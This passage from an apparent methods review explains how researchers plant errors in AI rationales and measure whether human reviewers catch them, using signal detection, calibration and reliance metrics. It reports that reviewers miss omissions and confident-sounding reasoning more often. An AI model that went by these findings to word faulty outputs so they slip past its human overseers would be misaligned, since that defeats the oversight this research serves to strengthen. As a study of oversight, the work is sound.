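5. A program inserts the remaining edits into the paper.

Nguyen and colleagues then examined 40 of the planted errors by hand. They judged 33 valid, five ambiguous, and two not errors. Most of the doubtful cases were altered numbers or empirical claims. A perfect reviewer who flagged only the valid errors would have scored about 82 percent on this sample. The best AI system in the main test caught 71.6 percent of the planted errors, so it may be closer to the highest achievable score than it looks. That highest score is uncertain, because with only 40 items audited, the true share of valid errors could be anywhere from roughly 67 to 93 percent.

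They also warned that language models may plant the kinds of errors that language models readily notice, which could make AI reviewers' scores too high. The direction of the bias is harder to predict for human reviewers, but experts might care about different mistakes.

### Selecting natural errors

Researchers who use a model's own mistakes don't have to invent realistic ones, but they do have to find enough of them. For *HalluPeer* (2026), two experts compared 1,161 reviews of conference papers with the papers and found 20 false statements of the kind they were looking for, a rate of about 1.7 percent. At that rate, they would have had to read nearly 6,000 reviews to collect 100 examples.

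Errors were more common in AI rationales. Zhang and Wu audited 100 unaltered rationales and found 11 with the kinds of errors they had been planting. Eight of the 11 came from a set of questions that take two to four steps to answer. As in the bird study, researchers who used only these naturally occurring errors would have trouble separating the effect of a bad rationale from the effect of a hard question.

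Natural errors also come in groups. *OptArgus* (2026) concerns mistakes that language models make when they turn a written problem into equations for a computer to solve. One output may contain several errors that affect each other, and some apparent errors only result from an earlier one. Experts therefore labelled each natural output as a whole instead of sorting every fault into a detailed subtype. When a reviewer flags such an output, researchers cannot tell which fault prompted the objection.

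Researchers can also take a middle way, which Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, call semi-natural. They withhold information the model needs, or choose questions it is likely to get wrong, and keep the resulting mistakes. With the invented post, they could hide the word "Somalis" while the filter chose its tags and then show reviewers the full text. The filter might well tag "the council" as the target. The mistake would be the filter's own, but a collection made this way would contain too many errors caused by missing words.

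### Checking the edits

Whatever the method, somebody has to inspect the items before reviewers see them. The checks below apply to tags and to written rationales.

| Check | How to do it |
|---|---|
| The intended error is present | Someone who did not make the edit confirms that the new version is false |
| Nothing else has changed | Compare the two versions word by word, then work out again whether the verdict is right and whether the rationale supports it |
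| Length and fluency match | See whether a simple program can separate faulty from clean items by length or wording alone |
| A reviewer could find the error | Give a person exactly what reviewers will see, with plenty of time |
| Types and frequencies resemble real outputs | Sort a sample of the model's own errors into the same types and compare the shares |

People who inspect items one at a time can easily miss a difference in length or wording. Ivanov and colleagues asked ten annotators to check 50 items each, and the annotators agreed with 90 to 97 percent of the labels, depending on the type. But the researchers also found that 99 percent of the answers offering an action that no available tool could perform ended with "Would you like...". Even if every label were right, a detector could learn to look for that phrase, and so could a human reviewer who sees hundreds of items.

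The researchers replaced the phrase and added similar offers to correct answers, together with tools that could fulfil them. Length also distinguished the wrong answers, since unsupported additions made them longer than clean ones. The researchers made some of these long answers correct by adding the missing facts to the tool's output and leaving the answers' wording unchanged, so that both groups included long answers.

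Such giveaways can be strong. *PARALLAX* (2026) reports how well wording alone separates wrong answers from right ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score was 0.98 for HaluEval, a widely used set of errors written by ChatGPT, and 0.71 for a medical dataset. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) also describes consistent length patterns in HaluEval's answers. If reviewers did well on such items, researchers could not be sure that the reviewers had checked any facts.

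Reviewers must also be able to find the error. If a rationale cites the author's earlier posts and the researcher changes what it says about them, a reviewer who sees only the current post cannot detect the change, so the researcher could learn nothing from a miss. Zhang and Wu tested their material on a person who saw the question, the evidence, the answer and the rationale, but did not know which rationales were corrupted. They declined to accept 28 of 30 outputs with corrupted rationales and accepted 17 of 20 with original or paraphrased ones. A careful reader could therefore find most of the errors.

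This check is simpler when each item has one error in a known place. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) and *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) both showed participants chains of reasoning with errors of this kind.

For the last check, Ivanov and colleagues compared their planted errors with 2,155 faulty answers that small language models had produced unprompted.

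| Type of error | Planted | Natural |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported addition | 35.0% | 29.8% |
| Offer or claim of an action no tool could perform | 32.2% | 23.3% |
| Omission | 22.2% | 32.7% |
| Contradiction of the tool's output | 10.6% | 14.2% |

The researchers considered the distributions of natural and planted errors close, although omissions were the most common natural error and only the third most common planted one. AI judges had sorted the natural errors, so the share of each type is approximate. Omissions also dominated the tagger's errors in the DALPHI study, so a test made up mainly of invented tags could give a poor picture of how reviewers handle a real system.

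The overall frequency of errors is harder to match. If 1.7 percent of items were faulty, a reviewer would see about one error in 60 items. Most studies have to plant far more, which may make reviewers more suspicious.

### Are planted errors as hard to find as natural ones?

The more control researchers have over an error, the less natural it tends to be. An isolated fault is easy to score and compare across reviewers, but real faults may be spread over several places or hard to describe. Planted errors may therefore be easier or harder to find than real ones, depending on how researchers choose them.

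In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI compared two sets of bugs while training CriticGPT, a model that points out mistakes in computer code. For the first set, paid programmers added subtle bugs to code written by ChatGPT and described each bug as if they had caught it in a review. They were also supposed to check that an AI critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, but the researchers did not strictly enforce this. The second set contained natural bugs that a human rater had already noticed in ChatGPT's code.

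The planted bugs were more severe on average than the natural ones and harder for people to catch. Raters judged human reviewers' critiques complete more often for the natural bugs. But this doesn't show that planted bugs are generally harder, because the researchers selected both sets in ways that favoured this result. The programmers tried to plant bugs that a critic would miss, and the natural set could not include bugs that nobody had noticed.

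McAleese and colleagues found that raters agreed more often about which critique was better when they had a description of a planted bug, which shows why researchers value control over the errors. They also trained models to tell altered code from unaltered code. Small models struggled, which suggests that the edits left no obvious trace, but larger models did better.

*RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026), a later comparison, suggested the opposite. It tested 12 language models as reviewers of code that describes computer chips. Each of 42 designs had a correct version, a version with a real bug written by a language model, and a version with a simple planted change, such as a swapped operator. The reviewers missed the real bug in 28 of 504 reviews, but the planted one in only 9 of 504. They wrongly rejected the correct versions about equally often in the two tests (22 and 21 percent of the time),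 so a general tendency to reject more code does not explain the difference. Mahmud suggests that a planted change alters one visible symbol, whereas a model's own bug is part of code that the model generated to look right.

The natural bugs needed checking too. Of the 120 designs that Mahmud first collected, six had failed their tests because of quirks in the simulator rather than logical errors. These six accounted for half of the bugs that reviewers had apparently missed.

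*Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026) reports a much larger gap for AI reviewers of ordinary software. Their F1 score was 0.847 with planted bugs and 0.066 on real samples alone. The planted bugs were familiar and affected a median of five lines, and each item had only one. F1 also depends on how common faults are, so part of the drop may be due to a different share of faulty code.

The hit rate for planted errors could thus be higher or lower than for natural ones. These comparisons all concern computer code, and only OpenAI's included human reviewers. But Mahmud's design could be adapted to tagged posts. Researchers would take posts that a filter had tagged wrongly, have experts correct the tags, and plant one error in each corrected set. If they randomly assigned moderators to the natural or planted version of each post, a difference in hit rates could not come from the posts themselves.

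## How are noticing and calibration measured?

A hit rate depends on what researchers count as a hit. One study might count a low trust rating as a sign that the reviewer noticed something wrong, while another might count a hit only if the reviewer corrected the explanation. Measures that require more work from reviewers usually give better evidence, but they also reveal more about what the researchers are looking for.

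### From trust ratings to changed decisions

Trust ratings are the weakest evidence. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023), 200 people used an AI's advice to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Some also saw which words had influenced the advice. They corrected more of their own mistakes when the AI was right than people who saw only the advice, yet the two groups' average trust was nearly the same, at 4.40 and 4.45 out of 7. A trust rating also covers the whole session, so it cannot show which rationales a reviewer doubted.

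People's ratings of their own reliance also do not predict their behaviour well. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the ratings correlated moderately with how often people followed an AI's advice (r = 0.425) and weakly with how often they used its explanations (r = 0.26). Squaring these correlations shows that the ratings account for about 18 percent of the variation in following advice and 7 percent of the variation in using explanations.

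Agreement, the share of items on which the reviewer's decision matches the AI's, at least records behaviour. Eight of the 22 experiments reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reported it. But agreement doesn't show whether the AI was right or whether the reviewer would have reached the same answer alone. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) also cites evidence that people who agree with an AI's conclusion can look less closely at its reasoning.

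A more direct approach is to ask reviewers, for every item, whether the rationale contains an error. If some rationales have no errors, the answers give both a hit rate and a false-alarm rate. But a "yes" doesn't show what the reviewer objected to. In the Snapchat post about Muslim countries, a moderator might answer "yes" because they reject the label on "terrorists", and never notice that the tags name the wrong target.

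Asking the question also changes the task, because a moderator who must answer it a hundred times will inspect the tags more closely than one who only rules on the posts. Without such a prompt, people may read little of an explanation, as Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) found by accident in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*. Their participants predicted whether students would drop out of university. To test attention, the researchers hid an instruction in one of the AI's explanations, and 87 percent of participants failed to follow it.

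Some participants may have read the instruction and refused to follow it because it told them to choose the wrong answer. But in 44.8 percent of cases, participants spent less than five seconds on the explanation. Their decisions were still about as accurate as those of people in an earlier laboratory study, so people can miss something in an explanation without making a bad decision.

Researchers can estimate the effect of asking about errors by asking a random half of the reviewers and comparing the two groups' decisions and reading times. They can also wait until the last item to ask everyone whether anything seemed wrong, although reviewers may have forgotten what they noticed by then.

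Asking reviewers to locate the error keeps many objections to other parts of the explanation from being counted as noticing it. In the invented post "Somalis are rats, and the council keeps giving them flats", the reviewer would have to click on "the council" to show they had found the hallucinated span. If the error is a dropped tag, there is nothing to click on, so the interface must also let reviewers select untagged words. Reviewers can still guess correctly, since a random click on one of four tags would be right a quarter of the time.

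Reviewers can also name the type of error, for example by choosing between omission, hallucination and contradiction. This shows whether someone who clicked on "Somalis" thought a label was missing or an existing label was false. But reviewers learn what to look for from the list of types, and some errors, such as a label moved from one word to another, fit two types.

A reviewer who edits the rationale correctly must have known what was wrong and how to fix it. But a reviewer who leaves it unedited may still have seen the fault and decided that fixing it was too much work. Requiring corrections can also reduce the behaviour being measured. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. Half of them had to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected one, and they rejected fewer figures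 than the other half.

A changed decision is the strongest evidence that a rationale mattered, but it doesn't prove that the reviewer noticed the rationale's error, because reviewers can overturn a wrong answer by reading the post alone. Researchers who want to study noticing and its consequences have to record both.

### Separating sensitivity from suspicion

Reviewers who flag more errors may be better at recognising them or just more suspicious. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals, separates ability from suspicion. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes using it to study how well people catch an AI's inaccurate or unfair outputs.

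Signal detection theory assumes that each rationale seems wrong to the reviewer to some degree, and that the reviewer flags every rationale above some threshold. Faulty rationales seem more wrong on average than clean ones, but the two groups overlap, so some clean rationales seem more wrong than some faulty ones. In the simplest version, how wrong the rationales seem follows a bell curve in each group, and both curves have the same spread.

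Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the averages of the two groups in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the distance of the reviewer's threshold from the point midway between those averages. The formulas are

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. For example, z(0.5) is 0 because half of the curve lies below its centre. A d′ of 0 means that the reviewer cannot tell faulty rationales from clean ones. A positive c means that the reviewer is reluctant to flag, and a negative c means that they flag readily.

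The sign of c depends on which response the researchers count as a "yes". In *Beyond AI advice* (2026), "yes" meant accepting the AI's advice, so a negative c means that a person readily accepts advice, which is roughly the opposite of a reviewer who readily flags errors.

In an invented case, a reviewer checks 100 rationales, of which 20 are faulty.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
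| Faulty | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Clean | 8 | 72 | 80 |

The hit rate is 12/20 = 0.60 and the false-alarm rate is 8/80 = 0.10. Since z(0.60) ≈ 0.25 and z(0.10) ≈ −1.28,

d′ ≈ 0.25 + 1.28 = 1.53

c ≈ −½ (0.25 − 1.28) ≈ 0.51

The reviewer can tell the two groups apart fairly well but hesitates to flag. Of the 20 flags, 12 are right, or 60 percent.

Suppose a second reviewer flags 15 of the faulty rationales and 16 of the clean ones. This reviewer has a higher hit rate, 75 percent, but d′ is 1.52, almost the same as before, while c has changed to 0.08. The second reviewer is about as good as the first at telling the rationales apart but needs less evidence before flagging one.

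Overall accuracy would have been even more misleading. The first reviewer handled 84 of the 100 rationales correctly and the second 79, but someone who never flagged anything would have scored 80. Reviewers with the same accuracy can also have different habits, so *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) recommends d′ and c for comparing AI systems that seem to help people equally.

### When errors are rare

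The share of flags that are right depends on how many of the rationales are faulty, but d′ and c do not. Suppose the first reviewer moves to a job where only 2 percent of rationales are faulty, and keeps the same hit and false-alarm rates. Among 1,000 rationales, the reviewer again catches 12 of the 20 faulty ones, but also flags 10 percent of the 980 clean ones, which adds 98 false alarms. Only about 11 percent of the 110 flags are right.

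A study with many planted errors can therefore make a reviewer's flags look far more reliable than they would be at work. This calculation also assumes that people check as carefully when errors are rare, which may not be true.

A reviewer who wants the best results should need more evidence before flagging when errors are rare, and less when a missed error would be costly. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, give the standard rule for the best threshold. They are developing a commercial test of how well people work with AI. In terms of rationales, a reviewer should flag when the impression is at least β times as likely to come from a faulty rationale as from a clean one, where

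β = (share clean ÷ share faulty) × (stakes on a clean item ÷ stakes on a faulty item).

The stakes on an item are the value of judging it correctly (passing a clean item or catching a faulty one) plus the loss from judging it wrongly (raising a false alarm on a clean item or missing a faulty one).

Whether a reviewer is too suspicious depends on how many rationales are faulty and on the stakes, as well as on the reviewer's threshold. The invented reviewer's threshold corresponds to a β of about 2.2, which is e raised to the power d′ × c. When 20 percent of rationales are faulty, there are 4 clean ones for each faulty one, and this threshold is ideal if the stakes on a faulty item are about 1.8 times those on a clean one. When 2 percent are faulty, the ratio is 49 to 1, and the same threshold is ideal only if the stakes on a faulty item are about 22 times as high.

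The formulas for d′ and c give no finite value if a reviewer catches every error or raises no false alarms, because z(1) and z(0) are infinite. The usual correction, which Peh and colleagues also recommend, adds 0.5 to the numbers of hits and false alarms and 1 to the numbers of faulty and clean rationales. A reviewer who flags all of four faulty rationales then has a hit rate of 4.5/5, or 0.9. But d′ is still imprecise when there are so few items. Even with the 20 faulty and 80 clean rationales of the invented case, its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.9 to 2.2.

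The assumption of equal spread may also fail. If researchers plant both obvious and subtle errors, the faulty rationales will probably vary more than the clean ones. In that case, reviewers can rate their suspicion on a scale instead of answering yes or no, and researchers can use the ratings to calculate how often a randomly chosen faulty rationale looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. This calculation does not assume bell curves. The result would be 50 percent for a reviewer who guessed, and about 86 percent for one with a d′ of 1.53 if the simple model held.

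A low d′ doesn't show why a reviewer missed the errors. According to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), people who monitor an AI must have access to the relevant clue and notice it, and their expectations and how serious they think a mistake would be then affect how they interpret it. For example, a moderator who can't see the post that a reply refers to may miss a wrong tag even if they read carefully.

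### Scoring an edited rationale

When reviewers can edit tags, researchers can score the final tags against the gold rationale with F1, as Calabrese, Ross and Lapata did for their model's trees. F1 combines precision, the share of the reviewer's final tags that are in the gold rationale, and recall, the share of the gold rationale's tags that are in the reviewer's final version.

The gold rationale for the invented post has three tags, two on "Somalis" and one on "are rats". The faulty version adds a fourth, on "the council". The table shows the scores for four possible responses.

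| What the reviewer does | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes nothing | 3/4 | 3/3 | 0.86 |
| Deletes the tag on "the council" | 3/3 | 3/3 | 1.00 |
| Deletes the target tag on "Somalis" | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0.67 |
| Deletes the tags on "the council" and "are rats" | 2/2 | 2/3 | 0.80 |

A reviewer who does nothing scores 0.86 because most of the rationale was already right. A reviewer who corrects the error but also deletes a correct tag scores lower, at 0.80. Researchers can avoid this problem by scoring the edits instead of the final tags. Only one edit was necessary here. The second reviewer made that edit and an unnecessary one, so their recall is 1/1 and their precision is 1/2. The reviewer who did nothing has a recall of 0/1.

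These scores treat tags as either matching or not. *MQM Re-Annotation* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2025) had professional translators mark errors in translations and revise existing markings, and compared the results character by character. It gave half credit if two people had marked the same character but disagreed about how serious the error was. If a reviewer shortens a marking from "are rats" to "rats", all four remaining characters match, but they cover only four of the original eight, so the F1 is 0.67. Exact matching would give the shortened marking no credit.

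Even experts working separately often mark different words. The character-level F1 between pairs of translators' initial markings was only 0.31 to 0.35. A reviewer whose markings differ from the gold rationale may therefore have chosen a defensible alternative, and researchers should compare reviewers' scores with the agreement between experts.

For planted errors, Riley and colleagues used a simpler score, the number of false markings each translator deleted, changed or kept. "Changed" is the hardest outcome to interpret because a reviewer who shrinks a false marking has paid attention to it but has not rejected it. In *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (2024), annotators often resized the markings that an AI had suggested, usually by making them smaller.

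Averages can also hide large differences between reviewers. Riley and colleagues' English–German translators kept 24.8 percent of planted markings on average, but the median translator kept 13.5 percent and one kept 78.8 percent, so much of the problem came from a few people.

Beck and colleagues turned undercorrection and overcorrection into rates:

undercorrection rate = wrong suggestions accepted ÷ all wrong suggestions

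overcorrection rate = correct suggestions rejected ÷ all correct suggestions

If every flag in the invented case of 100 rationales counts as a correction, the reviewer undercorrected eight times and overcorrected eight times. The undercorrection rate is much higher, at 40 percent (8 of the 20 wrong rationales) compared with 10 percent for overcorrection (8 of the 80 correct ones). With a yes/no response, the undercorrection rate is one minus the hit rate, and the overcorrection rate is the false-alarm rate.

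Reviewers who can edit may also replace one mistake with another. Beck and colleagues' rates don't count this separately, because participants who rejected a wrong figure got credit even if the figure they entered instead was also wrong. Researchers can count these failed corrections separately for tags, but for free text, a human judge must decide whether the false claim is gone and whether the reviewer has introduced a new one.

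### Does the reviewer's confidence match their accuracy?

Researchers check whether a reviewer's confidence is well calibrated by asking how confident the reviewer is, as a percentage, after every judgment. They then group the judgments by stated confidence and plot the share of correct judgments in each group. On this calibration curve, points below the diagonal show overconfidence and points above it show underconfidence.

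The Brier score summarizes the result in one number, the average of (p − o)², where p is the stated probability that the judgment is right and o is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. A reviewer who always said 50 percent would score 0.25.

Suppose that the first reviewer in the invented case is 90 percent sure of all 100 judgments. They are right on 84 and wrong on 16, so the score is

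(84 × 0.1² + 16 × 0.9²) ÷ 100 = 0.138.

The reviewer's confidence is about right when they pass a rationale (72 of 80 passes are correct) but much too high when they flag one (only 12 of 20 flags are correct). If they had stated 90 percent confidence after every pass and 60 percent after every flag, the score would have fallen to 0.120.

But this reviewer would become badly calibrated after moving to the job where 2 percent of rationales are faulty. There, only 11 percent of flags would be right, while 99 percent of passes would be right. The reviewer's sensitivity would stay the same, but the right amount of confidence would change. Good calibration in a study therefore doesn't guarantee good calibration elsewhere.

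The Brier score also reflects how well a reviewer separates judgments that are likely to be right from those that are not, so two reviewers can have different scores even if they are equally well calibrated. Researchers should therefore report the calibration curve as well, and they need to record confidence as a percentage. Schemmer and colleagues asked for confidence on a seven-point scale before and after people saw the AI's advice. Such a scale can show that confidence has risen, but not whether 6 out of 7 is too high for someone who is right two thirds of the time.

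### Does reliance match the AI's correctness?

Calibration can also mean whether people follow the AI when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. To measure this, Schemmer and colleagues had participants decide alone, then showed them the AI's advice and let them revise their decision. Without the first decision, researchers cannot tell whether a person followed the advice or already had the same answer. The measure uses four possible outcomes of this process.

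| First decision | AI's advice | Final decision | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct reliance on the AI |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance |

Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is how often a person's final decision is right when their first decision was wrong and the AI's advice was right. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is how often their final decision is right when their first decision was right and the AI's advice was wrong. Someone who always followed the AI would have a RAIR of 1 and an RSR of 0, so neither rate means much without the other.

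In the hotel review experiment, highlighting the influential words raised RAIR from 29.6 to 38.9 percent, a result on the edge of statistical significance. RSR barely changed, at 71.9 percent without highlights and 69.5 percent with them, so participants had not simply become more willing to follow the AI's advice in general. By contrast, *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) reports that explanations with examples produced a higher RAIR than highlighted features alone but a lower RSR than no explanation, meaning that participants accepted more advice, both good and bad.

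Overall accuracy would not have separated these two patterns. A team can become more accurate either because the person distinguishes good advice from bad or because they follow more advice from an AI that is usually right (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*).

To study faulty rationales, researchers would calculate both rates separately for items with correct and faulty rationales. RAIR depends on items where the AI's answer is right, so a lower RAIR with faulty rationales would mean that bad reasons had made people less likely to follow good advice. RSR depends on items where the AI's answer is wrong, so a higher RSR with faulty rationales would mean that they had helped people resist the AI.

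Studies count different cases, which makes their results hard to compare. Schemmer and colleagues exclude cases in which the person's first answer matched the AI's, because nobody can tell whether the person then relied on the AI or on their own judgment. But in ten of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, researchers looked only at whether people followed right advice and rejected wrong advice in their final decisions. By that standard, a person who makes the same mistake as the AI and sticks to it has over-relied, even if they would have been wrong without the AI.

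Asking for a first decision also has a drawback. Spillner and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which people who had to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion agreed with it less often or over-relied on it less often. RAIR and RSR scores may therefore be better in a study than in a workplace where the AI's answer appears at once.

A reviewer can detect most errors and still be poorly calibrated in either sense. Suppose a reviewer flags 19 of the 20 faulty rationales but also 40 of the 80 clean ones, and reports 99 percent confidence every time. They have caught 95 percent of the errors, but they are overconfident because only 59 percent of their judgments are right. Another reviewer might flag all 20 faulty rationales with no false alarms, then reject the AI's answer in all 20 cases. If half of those answers were correct, the reviewer would have wrongly rejected ten.

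### Designing the study

Some rationales without planted errors should also look odd. Otherwise, reviewers could do well by flagging whatever surprises them. Peh and colleagues therefore place true but surprising statements beside the planted errors, and require test-takers to catch the errors and leave correct content alone.

Researchers can assign errors to posts at random by preparing a clean and a faulty rationale for each post and dividing the posts into five equal groups. They then make five lists of all the posts, each with faulty rationales for a different group and clean ones for the other four. Each reviewer gets one list at random, so everyone sees every post once and 20 percent of the rationales they see are faulty. Researchers can then compare how different reviewers respond to the same post with and without the error.

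Each reviewer sees both faulty and clean items, so differences in skill between reviewers do not distort the comparison. Other factors have to vary between reviewers. For example, researchers should ask only one group a question about errors, because people who have answered it cannot forget it for the second half of the session.

Mishra and colleagues combined the two approaches in an experiment with 240 people who judged used-car prices. Only some participants saw the AI's separate assessments of a car's photographs and specifications. Every participant judged some cars for which those assessments agreed and others for which they disagreed. The AI was right 75 percent of the time whether or not the assessments agreed, so agreement was no reason to trust it more. Participants still followed the AI more when they saw that the assessments agreed. If the AI had also been more accurate when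 the assessments agreed, researchers could not have told whether the extra reliance was sensible.

Like the analysis of the Snapchat study, the model that Spillner and colleagues used had a separate adjustment for each participant, but it also had one for each task. For flags, a similar model is

z(probability of a flag) = a + b × faulty + u + v

where *faulty* is 1 for a faulty rationale and 0 for a clean one, *u* is an adjustment for the reviewer and *v* one for the item. For a typical reviewer and item, *a* is z(false-alarm rate) and *b* is d′, while c is −(a + b/2). If researchers also let *b* vary, they can estimate how much reviewers differ in sensitivity. Adding everyone's flags into one table is simpler but tends to understate d′ when reviewers have different thresholds.

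Online studies also need to guard against participants using AI to find the errors. In simulations by Peh and colleagues, a current commercial model that was given the source along with a draft corrected every planted error in all 15 runs. A participant who pasted the post and its tags into a chatbot might therefore get a near-perfect hit rate without checking anything. Researchers can reduce this risk by testing people in person, or by asking them to explain their objections once they no longer have access to an AI.

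## Do reviewers notice errors in a rationale?

When asked directly, reviewers notice many planted errors, but they overlook missing steps far more often than false statements. The main evidence comes from *Critical or Compliant?*, in which Park, Deng and colleagues gave each of 800 American crowdworkers one item to judge: a picture, a short description of an everyday situation, an AI's reasoning steps, and its verdict on whether the behaviour was morally wrong.

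The chain of steps either had no errors or contained an omission, a contradiction or a hallucination, and the verdict was either right or wrong. This made eight groups of about 100 people. The 400 situations came from MORALISE, a collection in which people have labelled each situation acceptable or unacceptable. A verdict counted as right if it matched the label, meaning it agreed with majority opinion. Participants never learned which verdicts were right.

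### Building the faulty chains

GPT-4 wrote two clean reasoning chains for each situation, one that led to the right verdict and one that argued soundly for the wrong one. The researchers read all 800 and replaced any that skipped a step, contradicted itself or mentioned something absent from the picture and text. Their separate ratings agreed 96.6 percent of the time, and most disagreements were about whether a step was missing.

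An invented chain shows how they planted the errors:

1. A young man is sitting in a bus seat marked for elderly passengers.
2. An elderly woman is standing next to him.
3. Standing on a moving bus is riskier for her than for him.
4. It is wrong of him to keep the seat.

A language model picked out the sentences that mattered most to the verdict, and the researchers' program then altered the chain in one of three ways.

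| Error | Change | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | Delete an important sentence and smooth over the gap | Step 3 disappears |
| Contradiction | Reverse the claim of an important sentence | Step 3 becomes "Standing is no riskier for her than for him" |
| Hallucination | Add a plausible detail that the picture and text do not support | Step 1 adds that he is smirking at her |

A language model checked that each altered chain contained the intended type of error and no other. Two people then separately made the same checks on 120 of the chains, 40 for each error type, and also reviewed their grammar and coherence.

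The researchers also ran ROSCOE, a program that scores the quality of reasoning. Deleting a step worsened a rationale's score for missing steps by 2.38 standard deviations and barely affected its score for consistency. Contradictions worsened the missing-steps score by 1.24 standard deviations and the consistency score by 1.04. The example shows why both scores worsened, since reversing step 3 also removes the step the argument needed. Some participants may therefore have caught a contradiction because they noticed a missing step.

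### How many errors participants flagged

Participants first answered yes or no to "Does the reasoning contain a factual or logical error?" They then rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with the verdict and how much they would trust the system to make similar judgments without human review.

| Chain | Flagged, right verdict | Flagged, wrong verdict | Flagged overall | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
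| Clean | 4% | 27% | 15.5% | – |
| Omission | 31% | 48% | 39.4% | 0.75 |
| Contradiction | 55% | 82% | 69.0% | 1.51 |
| Hallucination | 51% | 78% | 66.3% | 1.44 |

The last column is calculated from the overall rates. For omissions, d′ is z(0.394) − z(0.155), or about −0.27 + 1.02 = 0.75. At that level, a chain with an omission would look more suspicious than a clean one about 70 percent of the time, compared with about 86 percent for a contradiction. The small difference between contradictions and hallucinations could easily be chance, but the gap between either of them and omissions is far too large to be chance. Each person judged only one chain, so these numbers describe the whole group and cannot be used to measure how much individuals differed.

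Participants flagged every kind of chain more often when the verdict was wrong. In the first version of their paper, Park and colleagues suggested that people examine reasoning less closely when they agree with its conclusion. The revised version adds that some participants may have taken a verdict they disliked as evidence of an error in the reasoning.

The false alarms support the second explanation. d′ was lower with a wrong verdict than with a right one, at 0.56 versus 1.26 for omissions, 1.53 versus 1.88 for contradictions and 1.38 versus 1.78 for hallucinations. So participants who saw a wrong verdict were more willing to flag a chain but no better, and perhaps worse, at telling faulty chains from clean ones. These figures are rough, because the 4 percent in the table represents only about four people. Some of the 27 percent may also have had good reason to flag the chain, since readers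 who are sure that a conclusion is wrong can reasonably suspect the argument for it, even if they can't say which step fails.

The verdict also affected trust more than the reasoning did. The average trust rating was 4.45 for a clean chain with a right verdict. It fell to 3.02 when the chain contained a hallucination, and to 1.97 when the chain was clean but the verdict was wrong.

### Did missing the error preserve trust?

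People who missed the error in a faulty reasoning chain trusted the system almost as much as people who saw a chain without errors.

| Group | Agreement (1–7) | Trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty chain, flagged | 3.30 | 1.99 |
| Faulty chain, not flagged | 4.08 | 3.12 |
| Clean chain | 4.21 | 3.23 |

The researchers randomly assigned the chains but could not assign who would notice the errors, so the results do not show that noticing an error destroys trust. People who saw a wrong verdict were more likely to flag the chain and also had another reason to distrust the system. If the groups were of equal size, about 60 percent of those who flagged a faulty chain had seen a wrong verdict, compared with 36 percent of those who did not flag it.

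That difference alone would create a gap of about 0.57 points in agreement and 0.39 in trust. The actual gaps were 0.78 and 1.13, so the verdict could account for most of the agreement gap but only about a third of the trust gap. The rest of the trust gap may exist because people lost trust when they found an error, or because people who already distrusted AI looked harder for one.

Participants were most likely to miss an error and still rely on the chain when the error was an omission. In 27.5 percent of cases with an omission, the participant missed it and gave a rating of at least 5 for agreement or trust. The share was 14.5 percent for contradictions and 13.0 percent for hallucinations. The paper's appendix gives higher figures for omissions, 42 percent when the verdict was right and 35 percent when it was wrong, but these are also well above its figures for the other errors.

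### The effect of a confident tone

The researchers also varied how certain the chains sounded. They had GPT-4 add words such as "might" and "perhaps" for a hedged tone, "likely" and "suggests" for a neutral one, and "definitely" and "without doubt" for a confident one. They told it not to change the content, and the versions were almost equal in length.

Participants flagged 50.4 percent of hedged reasoning chains, 47.0 percent of neutral ones and 40.5 percent of confident ones. In a model that allowed for differences between situations, a confident tone cut the odds of a flag by about 39 percent compared with a neutral one. The drop was largest for omissions. Agreement and trust hardly changed.

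Park and colleagues conclude that a confident tone suppresses error detection, but their rates for each tone seem to include chains without errors. The rates for the three tones average 46 percent, which is close to the average for all four kinds of chain (48 percent) and well below that for the three faulty kinds (58 percent). If confident wording also reduced false alarms, it may have made people more reluctant to flag anything without making them worse at recognising errors. A hit rate and a false-alarm rate for each tone would distinguish the two effects.

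### Why a missing step is hard to see

A reviewer can check a false statement against the picture or the other steps. But to notice a missing step, the reviewer needs some idea of what a complete argument would contain, which may mean working through the case independently.

Readers also fill gaps without thinking about it. Few people need to be told that standing on a moving bus is riskier for an elderly woman, so many would supply step 3 of the example themselves. Most everyday arguments are enthymemes, meaning they leave a premise unstated. Park and colleagues accept that some participants may have considered the deleted steps too obvious to mention. Their program chose sentences that mattered to the verdict, but such sentences can still be easy to guess. Some participants who "missed" an omission may therefore have reasonably judged that nothing was wrong.

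Even careful checkers disagree about whether a skipped step is an acceptable shortcut or an omission. Two AI models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, checked the same 400 clean chains and disagreed on 8.5 percent of them, mainly over subtle omissions.

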